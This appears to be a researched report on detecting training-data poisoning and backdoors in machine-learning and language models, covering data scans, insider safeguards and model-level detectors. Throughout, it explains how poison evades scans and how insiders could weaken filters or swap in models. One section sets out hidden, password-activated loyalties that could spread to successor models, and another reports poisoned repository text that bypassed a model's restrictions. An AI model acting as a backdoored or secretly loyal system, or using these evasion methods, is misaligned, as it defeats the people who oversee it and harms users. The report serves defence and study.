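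Activation clustering, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed, uses this difference in four steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations in the last layer before the output.
3. Take the examples with each label separately, compress their activations into fewer numbers, and divide them into two clusters.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

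The last step is necessary because the clustering algorithm always produces two groups, even from clean data. The simplest test compares the sizes of the clusters. In the experiments, clean examples usually split into two roughly equal clusters, while poisoned examples formed a small one. If the operator believes that an attacker could have supplied at most 10% of the examples with a given label, a cluster smaller than that is suspicious. A second test measures how clearly the clusters separate.

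The third test is slower but gives more direct evidence. The operator trains a new network without the suspicious cluster, then uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. If the network classifies most of them as stop signs but they are labeled "speed limit", the labels are probably false.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. For the reviews, they added a made-up signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The clustering step separated poisoned activations from clean ones more than 99% of the time, without any trusted data. The method relies on poisoned examples being a minority and on the network representing them differently from clean ones. All these attacks used false labels, which make such a difference likely.

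Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each example a score instead of dividing the examples into groups. For each label, the operator averages the representations of all the examples and subtracts this average from each one, which is called centring. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds the direction in which the centred representations vary most. This direction is the top singular vector, v. The score of example i is its squared projection on that vector:

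τᵢ = ( (R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v )²

Here R(xᵢ) is the representation of example xᵢ and R̄ is the average representation. Suppose each representation has only two numbers, the average is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). An example at (2.5, 0.5) scores (0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8)² = 0.01. An example at (5, 5) scores (3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8)² = 25, so it is far more suspicious. The operator discards the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network.

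The operator has to choose how many examples to discard. Tran and colleagues removed 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples they expected. If an operator expects at most 500, the scan removes 750 examples with each label, at least 250 of them clean. The algorithm repeats this for every label because the operator doesn't know which one the attacker chose. With ten labels, it would discard 7,500 examples to catch up to 500 poisoned ones.

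In the 16 main tests on small photographs, the attacker's trigger was a coloured pixel or a small shape. The scan removed all the poison in nine tests and left 57 of 250 poisoned images in the worst one. Before the scan, the trigger worked on 74% to 99.9% of test images. Afterwards, the rate was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation failed on the raw pixels, so the scan needed the network's own representations of the images.

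Tran and colleagues also proved that such a scan should work when the squared distance between the average poisoned and average clean representation is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group and ε is the poisoned share. This means the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart at a share of 5%, and about 77 at 0.1%. The constant is somewhat arbitrary and the scan may work at smaller distances, but rare poison is harder to find because it has too little influence on the main direction of variation.

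Careful attackers can keep poisoned examples from separating from clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that uses correctly labelled images in which the trigger isn't visible. The researchers ran the spectral scan on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and even gave it the class the attacker had poisoned. The scan found none of the poisoned images in most tests and almost half in its best test.

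In tests on computer code, *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that a score based on one singular vector was not always enough, and combined the projections on the top ten singular vectors instead. This matters for the software company if its assistant learns from code that customers submit.

### Why poison can look like an ordinary pattern

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that better algorithms alone can't fix these failures. To a learning algorithm, a trigger is a pattern that predicts a label, and clean data is full of such patterns. They conclude that no scan can distinguish triggers from these ordinary patterns without further assumptions about the data or the attack.

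In one demonstration, researchers pasted hats onto photographs of cats in a large image collection and kept the correct label, "cat". The trained model then tended to classify other pictures as cats when somebody added a hat. But some real cats wear hats, so an unpoisoned collection could have contained the same photographs. A scan that rejects this pattern would also have to reject similar patterns that arose naturally.

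Some triggers exist without any poisoning. Khaddaj and colleagues could make a model trained on the unaltered dataset answer "tennis ball" by adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else. They cite a similar finding for deer antlers. An attacker could use either object exactly like a backdoor trigger.

Every scan therefore depends on some assumption about how poison differs from clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four in earlier work:

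| Assumption | Defences that rely on it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The network represents poisoned and clean examples differently | Activation clustering, spectral signatures | The attacker designs poison that overlaps with clean examples |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | Searches for small patches | The attacker uses a larger, natural-looking trigger, such as a hat |
| Poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean examples | Inverse self-paced learning, which looks for groups of examples that help one another | The attacker uses correctly labelled poison, which can improve accuracy |
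| Common patterns are enough to classify clean data well | Groups of models that guarantee a correct answer despite a limited number of poisoned examples | Real data contains rare but useful patterns, so the guarantee covers little poison |

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a fifth assumption, that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the data. They define a pattern's strength by how much one more example of it changes the model:

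s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average result on examples with the pattern when exactly k of its training examples contain it. Adding one picture of a rare dog breed can make a model noticeably better at recognising that breed, so the breed is a strong pattern. Adding one more picture with grass in it changes almost nothing, so grass is a weak pattern. An effective backdoor must be strong at some value of k, because poisoning takes the trigger from having no effect to working reliably.

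The operator can't calculate the strength of a trigger that nobody has found, so the researchers traced the model's behaviour back to individual training examples. They trained 100,000 small networks, usually each on a random half of the data, and recorded how well each network handled every example. They used these results to estimate how much including each example in training affected the answer on every other example. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforced one another and removed the tenth of the data that appeared in these groups most often.

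They tested the new method on eight backdoor attacks, four with false labels and four with correct ones. In the first attack, a network trained on the poisoned data correctly classified only 19.9% of images with the trigger. The figure was 19.7% with activation clustering, 31.0% with spectral signatures, and 85.1% with the new method. In the other seven attacks, the new method brought it to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two to three percentage points, partly because the method discarded thousands of good examples.

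Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six of the eight attacks. It did worse in the other two, reaching only 71.3% in one of them. Both used correctly labelled poison, which breaks the method's assumption.

The fifth assumption can fail too. In one test, poison was so plentiful that even a random half of the data contained enough to make the backdoor fully effective. Adding one more poisoned example made no difference, so the measured strength fell almost to zero. The researchers corrected this by training on random samples of 30% instead of 50%, but an operator who doesn't know how much poison there is wouldn't know which size to use.

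Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some natural pattern is stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, so there is no reason for a scan to flag the trigger instead. But an operator has a reason to care more about the trigger, because the attacker knows about it and intends to use it, while the natural pattern may help the model do its job. Information from outside the examples can sometimes show which pattern was planted. If 300 ordinary-looking pictures of cats in hats arrive from one new account within an hour, their origin is suspicious.

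Training 100,000 networks is also infeasible for a large language model. Banerjee and Aarne list finding ways to trace behaviour back to training data that need less computation as an open problem. They think it may be easier to start from a specific harm, such as insecure code, and search for the documents that caused it, because the number of catastrophic behaviours may be small. The software company could do this only after deciding which harms to look for.

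### Comparing with verified examples

An operator who has already found some poisoned examples can use them as a guide to what the poison looks like. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, October 2026) uses a few examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. Most of its tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, used two clean examples from each class and two poisoned ones, 22 in total.

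That is far too few to train a classifier. Han and colleagues instead trained a network on a different image collection to give similar pictures similar representations. They then compared every picture in the suspect data with the 22 verified ones and calculated a weighted average:

score = Σ e^(τ·sⱼ) gⱼ / Σ e^(τ·sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the similarity between the picture and verified example j, and gⱼ is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number τ determines how much extra weight the closest matches get. The scan removes any picture with a score of at least 0.5.

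Small differences in similarity can decide whether the scan removes a picture. With τ = 13, for example, a picture with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.7 to all 20 clean ones scores 0.57, so the scan removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.85, it would score 0.41 and the scan would keep it.

The researchers first tested SAGE against three attacks that use correctly labelled images to cause an error on one chosen picture. Of the 50,000 training images, 500 were poisoned, and SAGE found at least 480 of these on average in every setting. It also removed about 270 to 510 clean images, a false alarm rate of 0.5% to 1%. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

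Scans that give similar protection can discard very different amounts of data. SAGE and a method called EPIC both reduced one attack's success rate from 95% to 5%, but SAGE discarded about 900 images, while EPIC discarded about 20,000, or 40% of the data.

Backdoors were harder to remove. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after each scan:

| Backdoor attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE, a refined spectral scan | SAGE |
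|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 46.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 34.0% |

Activation clustering nearly eliminated the Narcissus backdoor and had almost no effect on the other three, so an operator who tested it only on Narcissus would have greatly overestimated it. SAGE was more consistent, but the triggers still worked 27% to 46% of the time, which is useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. On an image dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned examples, though this cut one attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

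The main difficulty is obtaining the verified poisoned examples. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of subtly altered images with correct labels. Mistakes among the clean examples could also weaken a scan. In the same study, the performance of five scans that rely on verified clean data collapsed when less than 1% of that data was poisoned. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE with such mistakes, though an expert can check 20 examples more carefully than 1,000.

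SAGE is therefore most useful after an investigation. If the antivirus company's analysts confirm that two files are poisoned, a similar scan might find hundreds of related ones. But the published tests cover only images, and a malware filter would need its own measure of similarity. An attacker could also vary the poison so that no two examples closely resemble each other. That might weaken the attack, but the researchers have not measured by how much.

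### Asking a language model to judge

For text, an operator can use a language model as a judge to check each training example and reject anything suspicious. The judge can detect harmful meaning even when the words are ordinary, which Draganov and colleagues confirmed on several known attacks. On one dataset, where a word count found none of the poisoned examples, a judge that had been told how the attack worked caught them all with no false alarms. It also caught every example in two attacks that hid information in harmless-looking answers.

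The same judge failed against Phantom Transfer, an attack that Draganov and colleagues published in February 2026. Its training examples look like ordinary questions with short answers, but they make a model favour a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. Even when the researchers gave the judge the target, the method and examples, it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned data. At that rate, if detections were independent, an attacker who needed 250 examples to escape detection would have to plant only about 265.

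The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on what remained and asked it 50 versions of a question about its favourite person, country or religion. The table shows how often it named the target. As a control, they removed 10% of the examples at random:

| Target | Poison caught by the informed judge | Target named after random removal | After the informed judge | After paraphrasing every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
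| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Joseph Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

With 50 questions, each rate has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, so the results show little clear effect from the judge. Having another model paraphrase every answer helped more but did not reliably stop the attack. On the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing reduced mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24% but left mentions of the United Kingdom at 52%, higher than after random removal.

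Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that act on the data, including random removal, word counts, activation clustering, spectral signatures and a classifier trained on real examples of the poison. The classifier stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects this kind of poison in the data.

The result is limited because, by default, every example in the training set was poisoned. Clustering and spectral scans compare a suspicious minority with a clean majority, which this data lacked, so their failure is weak evidence of how they would do on mixed data. The failure of the judge and the paraphrasing is more informative because neither depends on a clean majority. The main tests also covered only preferences and short answers, and the researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

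The attack's success also depended on the share of poisoned data. In one test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. An outsider who contributes a few conversations to the software company's assistant would probably achieve little with this method, but a supplier of the whole fine-tuning dataset could achieve a lot. Adding trusted data should weaken this attack, although it made little difference to the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during fine-tuning.

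## How can tampering by insiders be caught?

Data scans work best against outsiders, who usually can't see what a scan looks for. An insider may be able to read the scan's code, privately test poisoned data against it, or switch it off. To catch insiders, an operator needs records of who changed what and checks that are outside any single employee's control.

### What insiders have that outsiders lack

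Banerjee and Aarne call the poisoning of web data "spray and pray" because an outside attacker can't control whether the poison survives filtering, whether the developer selects it, or what effect it has. Most fine-tuning data is private, so an outsider can reach it only indirectly, for example through user ratings, but an engineer at the software company could add 250 conversations directly to the final file. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet fine-tuning data less carefully than web data, because they expect attacks from the internet and may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

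Insiders may also know how the filters work. An engineer with a copy of the filter can rewrite a poisoned example until it passes, then produce more in the same style. An outsider might have to plant 25,000 documents to get 250 past a good filter, but this engineer would need to plant only 250.

Some insiders also have the authority to approve changes. Executives can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. Junior researchers and engineers have less authority, but they handle the data and the model's parameters directly and attract less attention.

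An insider can supply the trigger after release. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, describes an attacker who slips a password into the company's code or the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation.

### Documented cases

In the best-known case, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models (Fortune, 2024). It then sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, or $1.1 million (Insurance Journal, 2024). ByteDance alleges in the lawsuit that he tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, and that the tampering affected one research project but no official projects (TechNode, 2024).

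Even if they are true, this was sabotage of a training run, which differs from data poisoning. A saboteur makes the run crash, waste computing power or produce a bad model, which engineers are likely to notice, while a poisoner wants the run to finish normally and the model to score well. Direct damage to a model's parameters is also fairly easy to spot, according to Banerjee and Aarne. Setting parameters to zero leaves the zeros behind, and adding random noise makes the model's error jump compared with earlier checkpoints.

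In other cases, insiders deleted data or sabotaged systems. The OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026) describes an engineer in Beijing who deleted 89 terabytes of AI models and training data to free server space for personal use. The engineer was sentenced to prison. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* describes a case that did not involve AI, in which a man was sentenced to four years in prison for running malicious code on his employer's network. His sabotage cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars.

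Insiders have also stolen secrets. The OECD's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets; Economic Espionage Charges Overturned* (2026) reports that a judge overturned a former Google engineer's convictions for economic espionage, but his conviction for stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology still stands. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer lost his job and faced federal charges in October 2026 over an alleged listening device at the company's headquarters.

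None of these people is known to have poisoned a model's training data. Publicly confirmed cases of insiders doing so are extremely rare, if any exist. The main real-world poisoning that Banerjee and Aarne describe was the work of an outsider, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. By their account, he put text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on, and that text let users bypass the model's restrictions.

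The lack of public cases is weak evidence that insider poisoning doesn't happen. Unlike deleted data or a crashed training run, a good backdoor isn't obvious, and a company that found one might not disclose it. Some people in the industry may also have a motive, since Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reports that people who develop AI started the Poison Fountain project.

### Signatures and hash trees

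A cryptographic hash reveals any change to a file, but only if the original hash is safe. An insider who can edit both the dataset and the list of hashes can replace the old hash with a new one. A digital signature makes this replacement detectable. The approver signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who alters the data can compute its new hash but can't sign it without the secret key, so the people who edit the data shouldn't hold that key.

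Large datasets are usually split into many files, called shards. One hash for the whole dataset would require reading everything to check a single shard. A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, avoids this. With four shards, the operator first computes their hashes, h₁ to h₄, then hashes them in pairs:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two hashes end to end. The approver signs only the root. To check shard 3, an auditor hashes it, joins the result to h₄ and hashes again to get h₃₄, then joins h₁₂ to h₃₄ and hashes once more. If the result matches the signed root, shard 3 is unchanged. The auditor needs only two other hashes, h₄ and h₁₂, called sibling hashes.

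Doubling the number of shards adds one level to the tree, so an auditor needs 20 sibling hashes to verify one shard in a dataset of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) shards. At 32 bytes each, a common size, the hashes total 640 bytes. If the dataset holds 100 terabytes, the auditor reads one shard of about 95 megabytes instead of the whole dataset.

An auditor who checks only a few shards can easily miss altered ones. If an insider alters 250 of the 1,048,576 shards and an auditor checks 1,000 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered shard is only about 21%. It's safer for the training software to verify every shard when loading it and to stop if one fails.

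A matching signature proves only that the data hasn't changed since someone approved it. If an engineer adds 250 poisoned conversations before approval, they will still pass the check. Minnich and colleagues warn about poisoned datasets and checkpoints, and a signature on a downloaded one shows who published it but not whether the publisher is honest.

Signing checkpoints also protects against a model swap, in which an attacker replaces the approved model with a poisoned one trained separately. Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically checking that the model answering users still matches the approved hash, ideally through a hardware-protected channel. Checking only the stored file could miss a change made after the model was loaded into memory. Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that compromising any one component of an AI system's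 hardware could let attackers change the model's parameters.

A model's parameters change at every training step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. An operator could save every version, but a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100,000 steps would require 2.6 petabytes. Banerjee and Aarne suggest research on training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly. If the auditor used the same data and settings and got a different model, something unrecorded must have affected the original run.

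### Logs, approvals and separate duties

A signature can't show whether data was clean when somebody approved it, so the operator also needs a record of the data's history before approval. Banerjee and Aarne call for a log of the data's original source and every filter and change applied to it. If a model wrote the text, the log should name that model, because some models can pass on hidden traits through harmless-looking text, especially to models built on the same base.

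Suppose the software company starts with 50,000 conversations. One program removes 2,000 duplicates and another removes 1,000 conversations that contain private information, so 47,000 should remain. If the final file contains 47,250, the extra 250 need an explanation. A careful insider would replace 250 conversations instead of adding them, which leaves the total unchanged. A second engineer can catch this by running the recorded programs again on the original data and comparing the hash of the result with the hash of the final file, if the programs always give the same output for the same input.

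The log must be hard to alter too. Each new entry can include the hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. An administrator could still rewrite the whole log, unless somebody else keeps a copy of the latest hash. Write-once storage, which lets staff add records but not change or delete them, makes rewriting harder. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for training data as well, along with copies in several locations, which would also limit the damage if an engineer deleted files.

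If two people must approve an action, one dishonest employee can't carry it out alone. Banerjee and Aarne would require two approvals for dataset changes, filter updates and new model releases. Before a release, someone independent should also confirm that the model matches the approved checkpoint, and the log should show who approved it, what tests it passed and how it should behave. Two people can still conspire, and a busy colleague may approve a change without reading it.

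The antivirus company's second approver can't examine 100,000 files a week, but can use the log to find the labels that analysts changed and review a sample of them. If analysts change 2,000 labels a week and 20 of the changes are malicious, a random review of 200 changes has about an 88% chance of including at least one malicious change. A random review of 200 files from the full 100,000 would have only about a 4% chance.

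Separation of duties applies the same idea to whole jobs. The analyst who corrects labels shouldn't also approve the dataset, hold the signing key or administer the log. Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving each filtering stage to a different team, so that no team knows all the filters a poisoned example has to get past.

### Planted samples for the filters

An insider who can't change the approved data may weaken the filter instead. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the insider can swap the filter for a less accurate one or interfere with its development, for instance by poisoning its training data. Checking the filter's hash reveals a swap, but a filter that was badly trained from the start will have a valid hash.

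A planted sample is a known bad item that a healthy filter should catch. If a healthy filter misses 1% of such items and a tester plants 200, the filter will miss two on average. The probability that it misses 20 or more is about 3 in 100 trillion, so that result would mean either that the filter has changed or that the planted items are harder to catch than the ones used to establish the 1% rate.

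Smaller changes are harder to detect. The table shows what would happen if the company investigated whenever at least seven of the 200 items got through:

| True miss rate | Expected misses | Chance of an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (healthy) | 2 | 0.4% |
| 3% | 6 | 39% |
| 5% | 10 | 88% |
| 10% | 20 | More than 99.9% |

With weekly tests, a working filter would cause a needless investigation about once every four and a half years. A filter that misses three times as much poison as it should would probably pass the first test, but it would have about an 86% chance of failing at least one of the first four.

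An investigation may find an innocent cause, such as a software bug or an update meant to reduce false alarms. The change log should show the cause. If the filter's miss rate rose on the day an engineer made an unapproved change, that engineer becomes a suspect.

The test fails if the insider knows which items the testers planted, because the insider could weaken the filter so that it still catches those 200 but lets the real poison through. Somebody outside the filter team should therefore choose the items, vary them and keep them secret. The planted items should also arrive by every route that real data takes, because an insider might exempt one supplier's files from the filter. Even then, the test may not detect an insider who makes the filter miss one unusual kind of poison, since the miss rate on everything else may stay the same.

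### Hidden loyalties

Some researchers worry about a more ambitious attack, in which staff or executives train a model to secretly serve them. A model with a hidden loyalty would pursue someone's interests across many situations and find its own ways of doing so, rather than giving one planted response. Forethought considers loyalties that are always active and loyalties that a password switches on. It also considers a password that only removes a model's safety restrictions, which an insider could use to get help planting a loyalty in a later model.

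Forethought worries most about a future in which AI systems do nearly all the work of developing new ones. A secretly loyal model could then tamper with the training of its successors, and every later model from the company might inherit the loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who could use such models to shape public policy or advance their own interests. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of concentrated power without accountability.

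Executives are hard to control with the measures above. Requiring approval by two people offers little protection if both approvers depend on the chief executive for their jobs. At least one of them would need enough independence to refuse, and the person who keeps the log would need the same independence.

Forethought wants AI companies to prevent anyone from swapping a widely used model or its system prompt, audit the finished model, and keep a record of all training data that nobody can secretly alter. The record matters because an auditor can't search data that an attacker added without a trace. Forethought suspects that leading companies reliably do only the audit. If so, an insider could train a loyal copy in private and substitute it for the model that passed the audit, without needing to poison that model's training data.

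The main objection is that nobody has shown such an attack would work. Banerjee and Aarne say that basic backdoors are already feasible, but current models lack the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for an attacker. They also doubt whether poisoned web data could plant such a complex loyalty. Forethought, which calls its note rough, concedes that these attacks could become catastrophic only with far more capable AI, and that existing audits could probably catch a secret loyalty.

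Forethought wrote that in January 2026, and models have become much more capable since, so the reassurance may not last. But greater capability alone doesn't show that an insider could plant a loyalty that survives further training and escapes every test. Operators can act before this is settled, because signing models, restricting who can change them and recording all training data also protect against ordinary backdoors.

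### Costs in speed and privacy

Hashing takes little computing time. At one gigabyte a second, a single processor could hash 100 terabytes in about 28 hours, and 100 processors could do it in 17 minutes. Human approval is slower, and if it takes a day, the antivirus company's weekly filter will always be a day further behind the latest malware. Banerjee and Aarne expect many of their measures to slow developers down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. They also warn that separating the filter teams could produce worse filters and concentrate power in the few people who still understand the whole system.

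Permanent records can conflict with privacy. If a customer asks the software company to delete a conversation, the company can't remove it from write-once storage. It could encrypt each customer's conversations with a separate key and destroy the key on request, keeping the hashes so that it can still verify the rest of the dataset. But a poisoner could make the same request to destroy evidence. The hashes of short, predictable messages may also reveal their contents, because anyone can hash likely messages and look for a match.

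Staff lose some privacy and freedom as well. OpenAI reportedly restricted employees' access to sensitive work after DeepSeek released a competing model (TechRadar, *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*). The alleged bugging has led to calls for tighter limits across the industry (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*). Such limits protect secrets and reduce the number of people who can tamper with a model, but they also leave fewer people who could notice tampering.

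Strict rules may also discourage employees from reporting what they notice. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, who answered the allegations against them in a published letter. OpenAI responded with a memo to staff and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Whether or not the allegations are true, colleagues who see such a dispute may become more cautious about raising concerns.

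## Can poisoning be found in a trained model, and removed?

A company that receives only a finished model, as the software company did when it built its assistant, can't use data records or data scans. But if it has the model's files, it can analyse the parameters and run the model on inputs of its choice.

The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of rounds, each about one kind of model. The testers trained clean and poisoned models, released some of them to research teams, and kept the rest on a server at NIST. The teams built detectors and submitted them to the server, up to about twice a day. A further hidden set of models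 helped show whether a team had just tuned its detector to the test. The testers released many example models in early rounds, but only one clean and one poisoned model in some later ones.

The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUC doesn't depend on any alarm threshold, so an operator can't tell from it how many clean models a detector would flag.

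### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in a model's parameters, also called weights, without running the model. Planting a backdoor changes some parameters, but the change is usually too subtle to recognise in a single model. The tester therefore collects many clean and poisoned models and trains a second classifier to tell them apart. In a simple version, the classifier calculates

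P(poisoned) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·t + b))

where t is the list of the model's parameters, and w and b are numbers that the classifier learns. A model can have millions of parameters, while the tester may have only a few hundred example models. One TrojAI team therefore kept only the 1,000 parameters that best separated the examples. The team also subtracted the parameters of a reference model, which left mainly the changes made by later training.

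A further difficulty is that the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order, so the same position in the list of parameters can mean different things. Sorting the values in each block of parameters solves this but discards their positions. For networks trained from scratch to read handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. For one design of fine-tuned image classifier, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, probably because models fine-tuned from the same original already have their neurons in the same order.

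### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards from the unwanted behaviour. With an image classifier, the tester chooses a class and uses the gradient to adjust a patch until adding it to almost any picture makes the model choose that class. The tester repeats the search for every other class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, an attacker may have planted a trigger for it. The method assumes that the trigger is small and always the same, and it needs far more computing power than weight analysis.

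Language models are harder to search because they have far too many possible triggers. A TrojAI team avoided this problem with a tool called BAIT, which searches for the attacker's planned response instead of the trigger. Training a model to give one fixed response strongly links each word of that response to the next. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same words regardless of the prompt. Testing tens of thousands of starting tokens is feasible, but the method works only if the backdoor has a fixed response.

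### What worked in TrojAI

The table compares the basic version of the simple weight classifier with the best trigger-inversion result from the same round:

| Task of the tested models | Weight analysis, AUC | Trigger inversion, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in pictures, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Classifying pictures, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Finding objects in pictures, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
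| Crossing a simple game board, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Crossing a board with random hazards, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Some rounds used models much like the malware filter. Trigger inversion scored 0.99 on classifiers of Android apps but only 0.71 on classifiers of network traffic. The classifiers of PDF files were small networks with two to seven layers, which the testers had poisoned with correctly labelled files. On these, weight analysis scored 0.67 using summary statistics and 0.80 when it learned from the raw parameters. A method that measured how strongly each feature of a file affected the verdict reached 0.99. An antivirus company would therefore have to test several methods on its own kind of model before trusting any of them.

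Weight analysis fell from 0.96 in one object detection round to about 0.5 in another. Detectors from the early image rounds also often failed on models from the next image round. Reese and colleagues found that detectors were very sensitive to details such as how fast and how long the testers had trained a model, and what the trigger looked like. A detector can learn these details of one collection of models instead of what backdoors have in common. Moving from images to language was harder still, because both the data and the model structure change. The teams had to rework their methods substantially for each new field.

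A large network with a simple task has many parameters it barely needs, so a backdoor can change them without leaving a clear pattern. Weight analysis worked best on small models and became less effective as models grew, while the effectiveness of trigger inversion declined less.

Detectors also raised false alarms on unpoisoned models. Reese and colleagues attribute these to "natural" trojans, which are ordinary patterns that can act as triggers without any poisoning, like the tennis balls in Khaddaj and colleagues' tests. For example, one classifier of satellite pictures had a sharply different error rate for military facilities in pictures taken between 8 and 9 a.m.

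To compare natural and planted weaknesses, the testers computed adversarial patches for clean and poisoned traffic-sign classifiers. Some patches recreated a planted trigger. The rest worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models, but less reliably than the planted triggers, which worked almost every time. A strong backdoor is therefore distinguishable from natural weaknesses, but one that works only half the time might not stand out.

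TrojAI's final report calls large language models a security crisis and traditional detection methods obsolete for them, even though four teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00 on language models in a 2024 round. Those scores came from an easy test. The triggers and responses were fixed phrases, each trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and the programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters. When the testers later ran the four best detectors on a small set of models whose triggers worked less often, scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors lowered the median detector's score by less than 0.05.

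Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found a related weakness by varying how intensely they trained a model on poisoned data. Both trigger inversion and classifiers trained on example models did significantly worse when the training was either gentler or more aggressive than the usual benchmark setting. An attacker can choose this setting, so a detector's benchmark score may be a poor guide to how well it would detect a real backdoor.

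### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner for language models that needs no example models and no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, including the poison.

The scanner first tries to make the model reproduce this data. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, so the model generates a message. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of the settings that control how the model chooses each word, to get varied outputs. In a test on 12 poisoned versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the trigger appeared in all of the training examples that the outputs most often matched closely.

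Next, the scanner searches the 510 outputs for recurring strings. It groups similar outputs by their fragments of four to six characters, keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. It then uses the strings from the largest group to build possible triggers.

The scanner then cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each sequence x in front of a few simple questions, and calculates a score:

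L(x) = average over questions of [ γA + δH + ζD ]

The numbers γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. All three parts tend to be low when x contains the real trigger:

- A is the attention that the words of the question pay to x, meaning how much the model uses x when it processes them. Poisoned models process the trigger almost separately from the question.
- H is the entropy of the output, −Σ p·log p over the possible next tokens. It is high when many next words are plausible and close to zero when one is nearly certain, as happens when a trigger forces a fixed response. The scanner adds penalties for sequences that only make the model stop or repeat itself.
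- D measures divergence from normal behaviour. It is the average log-probability, after adding x, of the words the model would have written without it. If x makes the normal answer very unlikely, D is strongly negative.

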